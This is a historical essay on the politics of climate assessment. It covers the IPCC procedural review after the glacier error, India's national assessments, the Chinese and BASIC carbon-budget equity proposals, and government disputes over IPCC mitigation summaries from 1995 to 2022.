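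### The review of IPCC procedures

On 10 March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, a group of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. The glacier error was one of several controversies behind the request. According to IISD (2010), a research institute that reports on UN talks, the reviewers examined the panel's management, public communication, use of sources that had not been peer-reviewed and handling of differing views. They did not re-examine its scientific conclusions.

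They reported on 30 August. According to PBS, they wanted an overhaul of the panel's management, more transparency, more attention to alternative views and a stronger communications policy. They also proposed an executive committee to act for the panel between its sessions. The panel had no such committee in January, when its leaders had to issue their statement of regret.

Governments took up the recommendations in Busan, South Korea, that October. Over the following two years the panel created the executive committee and adopted a policy on conflicts of interest, a procedure for correcting errors in published reports and a communications strategy. It also tightened its rules on sources, under which newspapers and magazines are now generally not valid. That rule would have excluded the article in Down To Earth, but the old rules already required authors to check the quality of each source,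 and the chapter's authors had ignored them. Embarrassment may have done more than the new rules to prevent another such error. Chris Field, who co-chaired Working Group II for the next assessment, said that his authors had tried to "triple check and quadruple check everything".

The changes dealt mainly with credibility, and did little about the doubts over legitimacy that Indian experts had raised in the 1990s.

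### India's own assessments

Ramesh launched the Indian Network for Climate Change Assessment (INCCA) in October 2009, before the row over the glaciers began. He said it brought together 125 research institutions. Journalists called it an "Indian IPCC", although Ramesh insisted it was not a rival. Mahony found that much of the network already existed, because the same scientists had prepared India's first official report under the climate convention. Most worked for government institutes, and university researchers played a smaller role.

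In May 2010 the network published an inventory of India's greenhouse gas emissions. In November it published a study, known as the "4x4 assessment", of how climate change would affect water, agriculture, forests and health in the Himalayas, the north-east, the Western Ghats and the coastal region. Ramesh wrote in the foreword that India should not depend on outsiders to learn about "our glaciers" and "our monsoons", and that the scientific consensus on many such effects was "debatable".

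The projections behind this foreword were quite conventional. Scientists at the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology in Pune produced them with PRECIS, a regional climate model developed by Britain's Met Office and used by over 100 countries. In such models rising greenhouse gases warm the climate, so the scientists took the cause of future warming for granted and studied how the warming would affect India. A minister could present the results as proof of scientific independence, but they relied on the same physics of human-caused warming as the IPCC's work.

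Ramesh influenced the choice of period. Modellers usually look at 2050 or later, when the effect of greenhouse gases is easier to distinguish from natural variation. He asked for the 2030s, and told an audience in Delhi that scientists should study periods "in which you will be alive to be held accountable". The earlier period gave other politicians a reason to take an interest, but made the results somewhat less clear.

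In June 2020 a different ministry, the Ministry of Earth Sciences, to which the Pune institute reports, published a fuller statement on causation. *Assessment of Climate Change over the Indian Region* found that India had warmed by about 0.7°C between 1901 and 2018, largely because of greenhouse gases, though air pollution and changes in land use had offset part of the warming. It also concluded, as the IPCC had, that natural variation alone could not explain the rise in global temperature.

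*Assessment of Climate Change over the Indian Region* differed from the IPCC's reports mainly in coverage, giving far more space to the monsoon, whose rainfall had fallen by about 6 percent since 1951. It attributed the decline partly to aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air. It also reported that glaciers were retreating in several parts of the Himalayas but not in the high Karakoram, where heavier winter snow had protected the ice. Siachen is in the Karakoram, which helps to explain why Raina had found it so stable.

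### Whether home-made science made acceptance easier

Mahony interviewed 27 scientists, officials, journalists and campaigners in Delhi in early 2012. Many of them saw the IPCC as a Western institution with little bearing on Indian concerns. When one ocean modeller proposed research that would feed into the panel's work, an Indian reviewer answered that "nobody reads the IPCC reports". Mahony argues that INCCA turned climate change from a global problem described by foreigners into a feature of India's own territory. A map of rainfall over its own districts lets a government plan in ways that a global average does not.

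The best evidence that this mattered politically comes from parliament. Around 2010 Ramesh was moving India towards voluntary emissions pledges that international bodies would monitor, and one member accused the government of "gifting away our carbon space". Ramesh replied that India had no need to be defensive about monitoring, because Indian scientists had shown that they could challenge received opinion. Having been right about the glaciers thus helped him defend a concession. He also argued that India should base its climate policy on its own interests rather than on the state of the negotiations, and he could cite INCCA's projections in support.

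None of this shows that officials came to believe something they had doubted. India had begun to shift its position in 2007, two years before INCCA, when Prime Minister Manmohan Singh promised that India's emissions per person would never exceed those of industrialized countries. Some commentators attributed the later shift to a fear of isolation. Even after he had his own assessment, Ramesh called the rise in sea level the one conclusion "on which there is no controversy", but said little about what warming would do to the glaciers. One group of Indian campaigners had already called that sort of vagueness "climate denialism".

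National assessments also carry a risk, because scientists on a government's payroll may be easier for ministers to steer as well as easier to trust. A minister used Raina's paper, for example, to support more than Raina had written. It is reassuring that the government scientists who wrote the 2020 assessment came to the same conclusion as the IPCC on human causation. Like China's national assessment of 2006, India's own reports brought the findings closer to the people who had to plan for them, but by the time they appeared, few in India's government disputed the basic physics.

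## China's carbon-budget argument around Copenhagen, 2009–2011

In November 2009, the month Jairam Ramesh called the IPCC alarmist, four Chinese scientists used a target from the IPCC's own reports to argue that rich countries were about to take far more than their share of the world's remaining emissions. The group, led by Ding Zhongli, a geologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, submitted its paper two weeks before the Copenhagen summit, where governments hoped to agree on emission cuts for the years after 2012.

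Ding, Duan and colleagues (2010), in *On the major proposals for carbon emission reduction and some related issues*, started from a limit of 450 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide in the air by 2050. They calculated how much the world could still emit, and who would emit it under the cuts governments were then discussing. In 1991, Agarwal and Narain had divided up what natural sinks absorb each year, whereas Ding's group divided up a carbon budget, a fixed total from which every tonne emitted is subtracted. But Ding and his colleagues doubted that anyone knew how much warming 450 ppm would cause.

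### Dividing 255 billion tonnes

Ding, Duan and colleagues (2009), in *2050 年大气 CO2浓度控制*, a paper from August on controlling carbon dioxide by 2050, had already set out the method for a looser limit of 470 ppm. For 450 ppm it works like this:

1. The air held about 380 ppm in 2005, so there was room for another 70. Each ppm contains 2.12 billion tonnes of carbon, which makes 148 billion tonnes.
2. Oceans and land were absorbing 54 percent of emissions. If they continued to do so, only 46 percent would stay in the air, and the world could emit 148 billion divided by 0.46, or about 323 billion tonnes.
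3. Clearing land released about 1.5 billion tonnes a year, or 67.5 billion between 2006 and 2050. Subtracting this leaves about 255 billion tonnes for burning fossil fuels and making cement.

The IPCC's 2007 report on mitigation had given cuts for Annex I countries that would fit such a limit: 25 to 40 percent below 1990 levels by 2020, and 80 to 95 percent by 2050. Ding and colleagues assumed that emissions would fall in a straight line between these dates. Annex I countries would then emit 80 to 101 billion tonnes, or 31 to 40 percent of the budget. Based on 2005 populations of 1.26 billion in Annex I countries and 5.25 billion elsewhere, this would be 63 to 80 tonnes per person in Annex I countries and 29 to 33 elsewhere, a ratio of 1.9 to 2.7. With forecast populations, the ratio rises to 2.3 to 3.3, because developing countries' populations were growing faster.

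Ding and colleagues called this "the IPCC proposal", although the IPCC had only summarized published studies and had given no total for developing countries. Ding's team assigned those countries whatever was left. But if the limit holds, the remainder is all that developing countries can emit, whether or not a report includes it. The calculation was useful mainly because it put a number on something negotiators had left unstated. Plans from the G8 group of rich countries, the UN's development programme and others did no better on this test.

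To estimate how long China's share would last, Ding's group assumed that China would get the average for developing countries. They also assumed that its emissions, which had been growing by 6 percent a year, would grow increasingly slowly and peak in about 2036 at more than twice their 2006 level. Under these assumptions, China would use up its 45-year allowance by about 2019 to 2021.

Even if China had frozen its emissions per person at the 2006 level instead of letting them grow rapidly, it would have used up its share between 2025 and 2027. The date also depends on the population figures used. Ding's group used forecast populations here, which spread the developing countries' allowance over more people. With 2005 populations, China's share would have run out between 2022 and 2024. Under any of these assumptions, China would have had to buy permits or cut its emissions steeply well before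 2030.

Ding and colleagues called the talks about percentage cuts a "trap". In their account, scientists first say that temperature is highly sensitive to carbon dioxide and that warming will be catastrophic. Governments then choose a limit of 2°C and convert it into a concentration of 450 ppm. Rich countries appear noble by offering to cut first, and nobody notices that the limit has already fixed how much everyone else may emit. Ding's group suspected that negotiators from developing countries had also missed this.

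At the 2008 summit in Poznań, according to Yang, China insisted that developed countries cut emissions by at least 25 to 40 percent by 2020. By Ding's figures, if they had cut by 40 percent instead of 25, China would have used up its share of the carbon budget only two years later, in 2021 instead of 2019.

### Start years, populations and permits

Yu (2015) recounts that several Chinese groups arrived at an alternative at about the same time, which was to give everyone an equal right to emit over a long period that included the past. Ding and colleagues traced the idea to an earlier Brazilian proposal based on countries' cumulative emissions, which Chinese scholars had then divided by population. Between 1900 and 2005, developed countries emitted 251 tonnes of carbon per person and developing countries 33 tonnes.

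Anyone drawing up such a budget has to decide whether past emissions count and, if so, from which year. The table below shows the effect of that choice, calculated from the Ding group's own data. Each country gets a share of the 255 billion tonnes based on its 2005 population, plus any allowance it had left unused since the start year or minus any emissions above its allowance. The last column uses the group's forecast of China's emissions.

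| Past emissions counted | China, billion tonnes of carbon, 2006–2050 | India | United States | China's share runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 44 | 12 | 2026 |
| Since 1990 | 58 | 57 | −7 | 2028 |
| Since 1950 | 80 | 77 | −40 | 2034 |
| Since 1900 | 91 | 83 | −59 | 2037 |

An equal division that ignored past emissions would have given China only 8 to 13 billion tonnes more than the cuts Ding called unfair. Most of China's larger claim came from counting the years before 1990, when it was poor and burned little coal per person. The United States had exceeded its share even if the count began in 1990.

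Ding and colleagues chose 1900 as the starting year because earlier data were poor and earlier emissions had raised the CO2 concentration by only about 19 ppm. They admitted in August that rich countries had a case for a later date, because some of those countries' emissions had gone into developing technologies that later benefited everyone else.

Fixing populations at their 2005 level gives governments no reason to encourage births, but it penalizes countries whose populations are still growing quickly. It also favored China, which had 20 percent of the world's people in 2005 and would have about 15 percent in 2050, according to the UN forecasts that Ding's group used. Allocating the future budget by 2050 population would have cut China's share from 51 billion tonnes to 39 billion, before any credit for low past emissions.

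Finally, governments must decide whether countries can trade their shares. Without trade, a country that had already exceeded its share would have to stop emitting immediately, which the United States could hardly have done in 2006. Trade would let it buy shares from other countries instead, turning its deficit into a debt. Ding and colleagues valued the G8 countries' excess emissions up to 2005 at $5.5 trillion, using the 470 ppm limit and a price of $20 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

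The group did not follow its own rule when it stated China's claim. By its accounts, China was entitled to about 90 billion tonnes under a 450 ppm limit and 110 billion under 470 ppm, but it concluded that China could "logically and morally" ask for 110 to 130 billion, or 43 to 51 percent of the 255 billion.

The larger claim relied on adding up emissions per person for each year since 1900. By that measure, the average Chinese person had fallen 55 tonnes short of the world average by 2005, which comes to 73 billion tonnes for that year's population. But China had far fewer people for most of the century, so it had actually left 40 billion tonnes unused. Ding and colleagues pointed out this problem but kept the larger claim.

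### Objections to equal shares

Critics of counting past emissions said that nobody had known at the time that carbon dioxide was harmful. Ding and colleagues replied that scientists had recognized its warming effect for about a century, and that whoever causes pollution should deal with it once the harm is known. Knowledge among a few scientists is a weak basis for blaming a government of 1920, but the duty to deal with known harm doesn't depend on blame. Critics also objected that people alive today should not pay for their ancestors' emissions. The group answered that people today still use the roads, buildings and industry whose development produced those emissions. This is a good reason for them to pay something, but it does not show that the benefit equals the debt.

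National averages let rich people share poor people's allowances, as in the Indian calculation of 1991, and this is harder to defend. In 2006 the average resident of Shanghai emitted 2.48 tonnes of carbon, nearly as much as the average person in Japan. Researchers from the United States, the Netherlands and Italy had proposed basing each country's cuts on how many high-income people lived there. Ding and colleagues rejected the plan because it allowed an American to emit 6.7 times as much as a person in a developing country other than China. That disparity counted against the plan's results, but Ding and colleagues did not answer the point about rich people in poor countries.

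Some supporters of equal shares had nothing to gain from the rule, even though it looked designed for China and India. In 2009 Oberheitmann, a German professor, proposed a treaty based on cumulative emission rights per person, in an article that also attributed about half of the growth in world emissions over the previous ten years to China. A German government advisory council published a budget proposal the same year.

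### The paper by experts from four countries

Brazil, South Africa, India and China had begun to negotiate as a group called BASIC. Their environment ministers would not accept a global target for emission cuts until governments had agreed on how to share the burden, and in February 2011 they asked a group of experts to write a joint paper on burden-sharing. According to the BASIC Expert Group's press release *Equity is fundamental* (2011), the experts launched the paper that December at the Durban summit.

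*Equitable access to sustainable development* (Winkler, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2011) stated that its views were not those of its contributors' governments. However, two people who worked in government ministries wrote the Brazilian chapter, and part of the Chinese team belonged to a research centre of the State Council, China's cabinet.

The experts began with a published estimate that emitting 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2000 and 2049 would carry a 25 percent risk of exceeding 2°C of warming, and emitting 1,440 billion tonnes a 50 percent risk. They doubted that the smaller budget was feasible, so they divided up the larger one, which had only an even chance of meeting the goal their ministers supported.

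Three of the teams calculated national shares. These are their results in billion tonnes, mostly of carbon dioxide, counting emissions since 1850 and leaving out past deforestation:

| Budget for 2000–2049 | Chinese method | Indian method | South African method |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 427 | 429 | 399 |
| India | 388 | 391 | 236 |
| Brazil | 61 | 61 | 113 |
| South Africa | 7 | 7 | 29 |
| Annex I countries | −239 | −282 | −474 |

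The Chinese and Indian teams both divided the total equally per person, but they drew different conclusions. The Chinese team wanted each country to have an account that it could balance by trading, so that a rich country could go on emitting if it paid. The Indian team pointed out that trading could not increase the total. By its calculation, developing countries were entitled to 1,607 billion tonnes when only 1,195 billion remained for the whole world, so they could not have had their full share even if every rich country had stopped emitting immediately. The Indian team therefore concentrated on how much developing countries could physically emit, and on the money and technology that rich countries owed them for the rest of their share.

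South Africa burned a lot of coal and had nearly exhausted its equal share. Its team instead divided the reductions from expected emissions among countries according to their past emissions, wealth and level of development. This quadrupled South Africa's budget and cut India's by about 40 percent, probably because a country expected to emit little gets a small budget even if it has to cut little. Ding had complained that foreign scholars' proposals tended to favour their own countries. This was true of the South African method, and also of equal shares, which favoured China and India, the two most populous countries and the ones that preferred them.

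The Brazilian team proposed measuring each country's responsibility by how much it had raised the temperature, and reviewing the shares every few years, rather than dividing up future emissions. Because warming lags behind emissions, this method favours countries that industrialized late. The paper puts Annex I countries' share of the warming at 90 percent under the Brazilian method and 74 percent in a more recent estimate. The first figure runs only to 1990 and the second to 2005, so the difference isn't due to the method alone. The Brazilian team also argued that climate policy should focus on fossil fuels. This focus suited Brazil, whose budget under the Indian method fell from 52 to 36 billion tonnes if the count began in 1970 and included forest clearing.

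Under the Chinese method, starting in 1970 also turned the rich countries' combined deficit of 239 billion tonnes into a surplus of 9 billion. The experts noted that international discussion of global warming had begun at about that time, which would answer the objection that earlier emitters had not known about the harm. But using that date would have given up nearly half of the historical claim against Annex I countries as a group and cut China's own budget from 427 to 363 billion tonnes.

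All the methods implied very large payments. The Chinese team, counting emissions from 1900, calculated a single transfer of $8 trillion at $20 a tonne. The South African team's lowest estimate of average payments was $231 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year by 2020 that governments had agreed on. The experts accepted that no formula would settle the negotiations and offered theirs as a standard for judging countries' promises. Campaigners were more hopeful. Climate Action Network's *Basic Climate Equity* (2011) called the paper a potential breakthrough, partly because it admitted that the carbon budget was nearly used up.

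### Doubts about the science

Ding's group could use the 450 ppm limit without believing in it. In August, Ding and colleagues wrote that the world had generally accepted the IPCC's conclusion that people had very likely caused most of the recent warming. But they expected the argument about causes to continue for a long time, because scientists had no reliable way to separate human from natural effects. They added that only a minority of scholars denied the greenhouse effect itself.

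Their main doubt was about climate sensitivity, the warming caused by a given rise in carbon dioxide. Model estimates ranged from 1 to 6°C for a doubling of the concentration. The group concluded that nobody had a solid basis for converting 2°C into a single concentration. The criticism was reasonable, and the experts from the four countries dealt with the same uncertainty by attaching probabilities to their budgets.

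The group's own estimate was much weaker. Since 1880, a rise in greenhouse gases equivalent to about 150 ppm of carbon dioxide had accompanied 0.6°C of warming, so a further 80 ppm by 2050 should bring less than 0.1°C per decade. This ignores the cooling from particles in polluted air, which had hidden some of the warming. The group's November paper cited the IPCC's finding that this cooling roughly cancelled the warming from gases other than carbon dioxide. If so, only the rise in carbon dioxide itself, about 89 ppm, should count, and the estimate increases to about 0.12°C per decade. Neither estimate accounts for the decades the oceans take to warm up.

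A higher limit would have benefited China considerably. Raising it from 450 to 470 ppm adds 93 billion tonnes to the world's carbon budget, an increase of more than a third. Doubt about climate sensitivity supported a larger budget, and the equity rule gave China a larger share of it. But taking that doubt much further would undermine the equity argument, because a right to emit is valuable only if emissions must be limited.

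Popular writers went much further. In *Low-Carbon Plot* (2010), Gou Hongyang called human-caused climate change a conspiracy by Western governments and companies to protect their way of life at the developing world's expense. Government-approved bookshops sold the book, the South China Morning Post reported in *Chop and change*. In a 2015 paper, the sociologist John Chung-En Liu found a distinctive nationalism in such books from 2008 to 2011, according to Annie Lab (2023), a Hong Kong fact-checking project. Ding's papers were scientific work, but they used some of the same language. He wrote that the G8's plan would be a rare example in history of an "unequal treaty", the Chinese term for the agreements that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century.

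The authorities tolerated the sale of these books, but that does not mean they agreed with them. According to Dialogue Earth, Chinese news media seldom reported sceptics' views because reporters had no habit of presenting opposing views on science. Liu told The World (2016) that some Chinese officials were almost certainly sceptics too, though their colleagues mostly shunned them.

Xie Zhenhua's remark in Delhi in January 2010 is the best-known sign of official doubt. Eco-Business' *China has ‘open mind’ on cause of climate change* describes how a reporter asked him about the IPCC's error over Himalayan glaciers, days after the panel's leaders had admitted it. Xie answered that warming was a "solid fact" and that mainstream scientists attributed it to emissions. But he added that others blamed natural cycles and that "we need to adopt an open attitude". The ministers beside him seemed surprised,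 so this was probably not an agreed position.

The remark gained China nothing obvious, though some observers took it as a bargaining move. At the same meeting, the four countries agreed that by the end of the month they would submit their plans for limiting emissions. Xie may have been careful not to defend the IPCC in front of his Indian hosts. According to The Transition Institute 1.5 (2022), foreign negotiators who dealt with him over the years described him as firmly convinced that rapid action was needed. A good diplomat would try to give them that impression, but he had no need to keep it up for more than a decade if he thought warming had natural causes.

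In these years, the equity argument coexisted with doubt about the science. Since 1990, China had blamed rich countries for their past emissions, and Ding's papers combined both arguments in Chinese and in English. One advantage of the carbon budget was that people who disagreed about the science could support it. An official who trusted the IPCC could regard equal shares as the fair way to meet a necessary limit, while one who suspected a Western plot could use them to show that the limit was a bad deal for China.

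Chinese sceptics still combine appeals to climate justice and national identity with disputes over the evidence. Chen and Ni (2026) found both kinds of argument in *Intersecting nexus of politics and science*, an analysis of 2,426 sceptical posts on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. The sample shows how sceptics argue rather than how many there are, although Chen and Ni also describe public scepticism as growing online, despite the government's firm commitment to cutting emissions.

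## Fairness disputes in the IPCC's mitigation reports, 1995–2022

Ding Zhongli's group complained in 2009 that the percentage cuts in an IPCC report had already fixed how much poor countries could emit. Those cuts came from Working Group III, which covers economics and policy and whose reports governments had disputed since 1995. Governments approve its summaries slowly, even by IPCC standards. *Summary of the 56th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton, Davenport and colleagues, 2022) reports that halfway through the 2022 approval session, delegates had approved only 3 percent of the mitigation summary, compared with 22 percent of the physical science summary and 10 percent of the impacts summary at the same stage.

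Cutting emissions costs money, so governments have more at stake in these reports than in those on physical science. The authors also have to make judgements about fairness before they can calculate much, unlike someone measuring the temperature of the ocean. For example, an economist adding up the damage from warming has to put a monetary value on a death.

### The price of a death

For the Second Assessment Report, a team that included David Pearce of University College London estimated the damage warming would do once greenhouse gases in the air had doubled. To add deaths to flooded land and lost crops, the team had to express them in money, so it used *willingness to pay*, the amount people would give up to reduce a small risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $15 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $1.5 million to prevent, on average, one death.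 Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. If people in a poorer country would pay only $1 each for the same protection, the value there is $100,000.

Those were the highest and lowest values the team used, according to the New Scientist article *Global row over value of human life* (1995) by Fred Pearce, a journalist who shared the economist's surname. The method gives lower values for poor people because it measures spending and they have less to spend, not because it assumes they care less about staying alive.

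In a hypothetical example, warming kills 10,000 people a year in rich countries and 90,000 in poor ones, and a fifth of the world's people live in the rich countries. The total damage depends heavily on how the economist values the deaths:

| Value of each death | Total damage a year | Poor countries' share |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million in rich countries, $100,000 in poor ones | $24 billion | 38% |
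| $240,000 everywhere (the average over those who die) | $24 billion | 90% |
| $380,000 everywhere (the average over everyone alive) | $38 billion | 90% |
| $1.5 million everywhere | $150 billion | 90% |

A programme that prevented all these deaths for $50 billion a year would cost more than it was worth under the first three methods, but much less than it was worth under the fourth.

*A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change* (Meyer and Cooper, 1995) reports that a draft IPCC chapter put the damage from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2 percent of world output. Aubrey Meyer ran the campaign against the chapter from the Global Commons Institute, a pressure group in London. He pointed out that preventing the doubling would cost more than 2 percent, so governments might conclude that it was cheaper to do little. David Pearce denied that his work on the chapter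 was a case for inaction.

India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to his foreign counterparts on 24 March 1995, just before the first summit under the climate convention. He called the calculations "absurd and discriminatory" and wanted them "purged from the process". He also objected to converting damage in poor countries into dollars at market exchange rates, because a dollar buys more there. Meyer's Global Commons Institute reproduced the letter in its *GCI submission to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Working Group Three* (1995). The letter uses the institute's own abbreviation for global cost-benefit analysis, "G-CBA", so the institute may well have supplied some of the argument.

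Nath did not question the climate science. He wrote that "decisive scientific evidence continues to disturb us" and complained that the economists had made the danger look too small. He would have had less reason to protest if he had privately thought the danger exaggerated. But India also had a bargaining interest in a high estimate, because it strengthened the case for cuts by rich countries. In the same letter, Nath rejected any new obligations for developing countries.

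Governments met in Geneva that July to approve the summary. Delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and others vetoed its section on the chapter and called for a single value of life, preferably the higher one. Indians were on both sides of the dispute. According to Down To Earth's *Choppy weather at climate meet*, one of the economists was R. K. Pachauri of Delhi, who later chaired the IPCC and defended it during the row over glaciers.

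David Pearce refused to revise the chapter and called the dispute "scientific correctness versus political correctness". He said that a common value might be legitimate but that the IPCC had not asked for one, and that averaging would barely change the overall conclusions. He also said that nothing in science justified valuing every life at the highest level. In the example above, averaging leaves the total unchanged only if the average is taken over those who die. He was right that no scientific finding requires the highest value, but none requires unequal values either.

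Meyer and Cooper argued that economists valuing climate damage should ask people facing harm they did not cause how much compensation they would accept, rather than how much they would pay to avoid it. Income limits what people can pay, but not what they can reasonably demand. Meyer also pointed out that the economists assumed incomes in poor countries would stay low, while the IPCC based its emissions forecasts on rising incomes there. If those countries grew rich enough to produce the forecast emissions, their people could also pay more for safety.

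The campaigners' own estimate was less convincing. Meyer and Cooper put the damage in 2050 at 12 to 130 percent of world output. They valued every life at $1.5 million, but they also priced land and other losses at rich-country rates, allowed for higher temperatures and added deaths from malaria and malnutrition. Their total therefore doesn't show how much difference the value of life alone made, and the range was too wide to guide a decision.

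IPCC rules required the summary to match the chapter, which the authors would not change, so governments used the summary to explain what was wrong with the chapter's method. In the final IPCC *Summary for Policymakers*, they agreed that there was "no consensus about how to value statistical lives" and that nearly all the studies had valued lives in developing countries at less than those in developed ones. They added that using a single global average could leave total damage unchanged while markedly increasing developing countries' share, and that using the developed countries' value everywhere would multiply the total several times. Times Higher Education reported that, according to the summary, the authors would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had valued lives equally, but the approved wording makes a weaker claim.

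The choice of discount rate, another judgement in the same summary, had an even larger effect. Economists discount future damage, giving it less weight the further away it is. Damage of $1,000 a century from now counts as $370 today at a discount rate of 1 percent a year, but only $7.60 at 5 percent, a nearly fiftyfold difference. Nath's letter does not mention discounting. Discounting mainly affects how the interests of people alive now are weighed against those of people not yet born, who have no delegations to represent them, whereas the value of a statistical life assigned different monetary values to the lives of Indians and Americans.

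The IPCC later moved towards the critics. Its 2001 report described using one average value for everyone's life, and in 2007 the IPCC said it had recommended uniform weights for studies that put a price on lives. This settled the most offensive part of the dispute, but not the question of whether cost-benefit analysis suits a problem in which some people cause the damage and others suffer it.

### Grouping countries by income, 2014

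Governments met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve the mitigation summary of the Fifth Assessment Report. The draft contained figures that divided countries into four groups by income per person and showed that recent growth in emissions came mostly from expanding developing economies, especially China. Governments removed these figures from the summary, but the income groups stayed in the full report and its technical summary.

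On the first day, Ottmar Edenhofer, a German economist and one of the session's three co-chairs, outlined the draft and compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to the navigators who choose a route. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), the draft's authors told delegates that their revisions had removed a paragraph on international cooperation that dealt with sharing the effort fairly.

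On the last day, Saudi Arabia recorded its "substantial disagreement" with the income groups that remained in the full report. According to Raman (2014), in *Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report*, Qatar, Iraq, Egypt, Venezuela, Malaysia, Maldives, the Bahamas, India, Syria and Jordan supported the statement, and Bolivia made a similar objection. China is not on her list. The countries that objected to the groupings at the end were not necessarily the ones that got the figures deleted earlier in the week.

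The Saudi delegate gave a statistical reason. Income and emissions tend to rise together, and countries move between income groups as they grow, so the chart partly reflects how countries are grouped. If a country passes from the lower-middle to the upper-middle group in 2005 and statisticians move it that year, the upper-middle group's emissions jump even if no country emitted more. If they instead keep every country in its latest group for the whole period, the upper-middle group will contain many countries that grew fast, so its emissions will also have grown fast.

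This is a fair criticism, but the alternatives the Saudis preferred have problems too. One was the convention's 1992 division into Annex I and non-Annex I countries, which counts Qatar, one of the richest countries per person, as developing. Saudi Arabia and Qatar had an obvious interest in not appearing in the same group as the United States.

India's interest is less obvious. It was a lower-middle-income country, so the figures would have separated it from China and shown how little its people emitted. It may have cared more about keeping developing countries together as a bloc. An income scale, unlike the convention's list, also moves a country up automatically as its income grows, so accepting the scale in a scientific report might have made it harder to reject in a treaty.

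Three groups of IPCC authors drew different lessons in the journal Science that July. Carbon Brief reported that Edenhofer and his colleague Jan Minx thought the summary was still scientifically credible because the authors had checked every change. But in the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, Edenhofer said that his team had tried to state its assumptions openly and debate facts and values rationally, and that "this enlightened approach came under attack in Berlin". He worried that the IPCC could become less relevant to policy unless it found a way to present policy assessments in documents that governments approve.

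David Victor, an American political scientist, analyzed the conflict over country groups with his co-authors Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi. Victor saw little hope of fixing the process. He told National Geographic (2014) that bodies requiring consensus "are very bad at handling politically difficult topics", and suggested that the public look to national assessments instead. He thought limiting the IPCC to safer subjects would not solve the problem, because its conclusions could not be separated from policy.

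Navroz Dubash, who worked at a research institute in Delhi, defended the approval process with Fleurbaey and Kartha in *Political implications of data presentation* (2014). They argued that the charge of government overreach rested on too simple a view of science and politics, and that approval gives governments a sense of ownership that no ordinary technical report can create. They wanted scientists and governments to talk more, and earlier.

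The Berlin deletions support Victor's diagnosis, since most ministers read only the summary and missed information that remained in the full report. His remedy would work less well for the countries in this dispute. A US national assessment would easily have kept the income groups, but India would have had little reason to trust it.

### The summary of 2022

Country labels came up again in 2022, when governments met online to approve the mitigation summary of the Sixth Assessment Report. The session took more than 150 hours and was the longest in the panel's history, according to Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A*. Jim Skea ran it without his Indian co-chair, Priyadarshi Shukla, who was ill. At the start, India said the panel must not sacrifice balance for speed, and asked it to cover historical responsibility and fair access to the carbon budget.

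The main chart of greenhouse gas emissions began in 1990. India, China, Saudi Arabia and others wanted the summary to count emissions from 1850, which increases the early industrializers' share. Bose and Bomzan (2022) report in *IPCC report on 'Mitigation of Climate Change' adopted after intense wrangling* that the United States, supported by Canada, objected to including emissions that had "happened many centuries ago". Bose and Bomzan attended for Third World Network, which sympathizes with the developing countries, but Templeton and colleagues, reporting for the independent Earth Negotiations Bulletin, also recorded the dispute over dates.

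The authors first said they had no information on all the gases going back to 1850. India pointed out several such datasets in the full report. The authors then explained that they had not assessed these datasets comprehensively, and a footnote now acknowledges the older data. India had also asked why the mitigation report used 1990 when Working Group I had estimated warming since 1850. India was using the physical science, which its delegates did not dispute, to criticize the economics.

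| What India and others wanted | What governments approved |
|---|---|
| Emissions since 1850 | 58% of net carbon dioxide emissions came in 1850–1989 and 42% in 1990–2019; the chart of all greenhouse gases still starts in 1990 |
| A comparison of developed and developing countries | No such comparison in the passage on regional emissions; a figure divides the world into regions |
| Emissions per person | The global average in the text and regional averages in the figure |
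| A table of the assumptions behind the scenarios | A statement that most scenarios make no explicit assumptions about global equity |
| Total future emissions implied by countries' pledges | Nothing; the co-chairs offered to record India's concern |

Both sides can use the figures for past emissions. India wanted readers to know that more than half of the carbon dioxide was emitted before 1990. But that was over 140 years, and the remaining 42 percent was emitted in only 30, so average yearly emissions since 1990 have been more than three times as high.

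The IPCC's *Figure SPM.2* shows each region's share of carbon dioxide emissions since 1850. Another panel draws each region as a rectangle whose height is emissions per person and whose width is population, so its area is the region's total emissions. A tall, narrow rectangle and a low, wide one can therefore represent the same total. The panel neatly addresses the dispute over totals and averages that Agarwal and Narain began in 1991, although ministers have to look at the figure itself to see how.

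The deleted comparison was much blunter. Developed countries, with 16 percent of the world's people, emitted 24 percent of greenhouse gases in 2019, while the least developed countries, with 14 percent of the people, emitted 3 percent. That works out to about seven times as much per person in developed countries as in the least developed ones. The United States objected to the label "developed" as political and out of date, and suggested grouping countries by income, the kind of grouping that Saudi Arabia and India had resisted in Berlin. The UN's statistical office had recently dropped the labels "developed" and "developing" from its classification, which helped the American case.

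Delegates also deleted a figure on investment in mitigation after China and the United States failed to agree on the terms "developed countries" and "developing countries". China evidently preferred having no figure to having one without those labels. A frustrated co-chair said that they had lost the figure "due to four words". It compared what governments and companies were investing with what they needed to invest, so poor countries lost evidence they could have used to ask for money.

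The argument about forests and sinks also returned. The authors estimated emissions from land with global models instead of the inventories that governments compile. India wanted them to use the inventories, which gave a total about 5.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide lower because they generally credit countries with more of the carbon their forests absorb. The authors kept their models because the inventories begin only in 1990, but agreed to say that using inventories was equally valid.

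India lost the argument over countries' pledges because the full report had not assessed their total emissions. Skea said that no government had asked for such an assessment during the formal review, but India replied that it had raised the point repeatedly. If Skea was right, the episode supports Dubash and colleagues, because the request broke the rules only by coming in the final fortnight and could have succeeded two years earlier.

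Not every objection was about fairness. The draft called the growth in emissions between the last two decades the highest "in human history", and China noted that the records went back only to 1970. Governments changed the phrase to "on record", which was more accurate. China had won similar corrections in Brussels fifteen years earlier.

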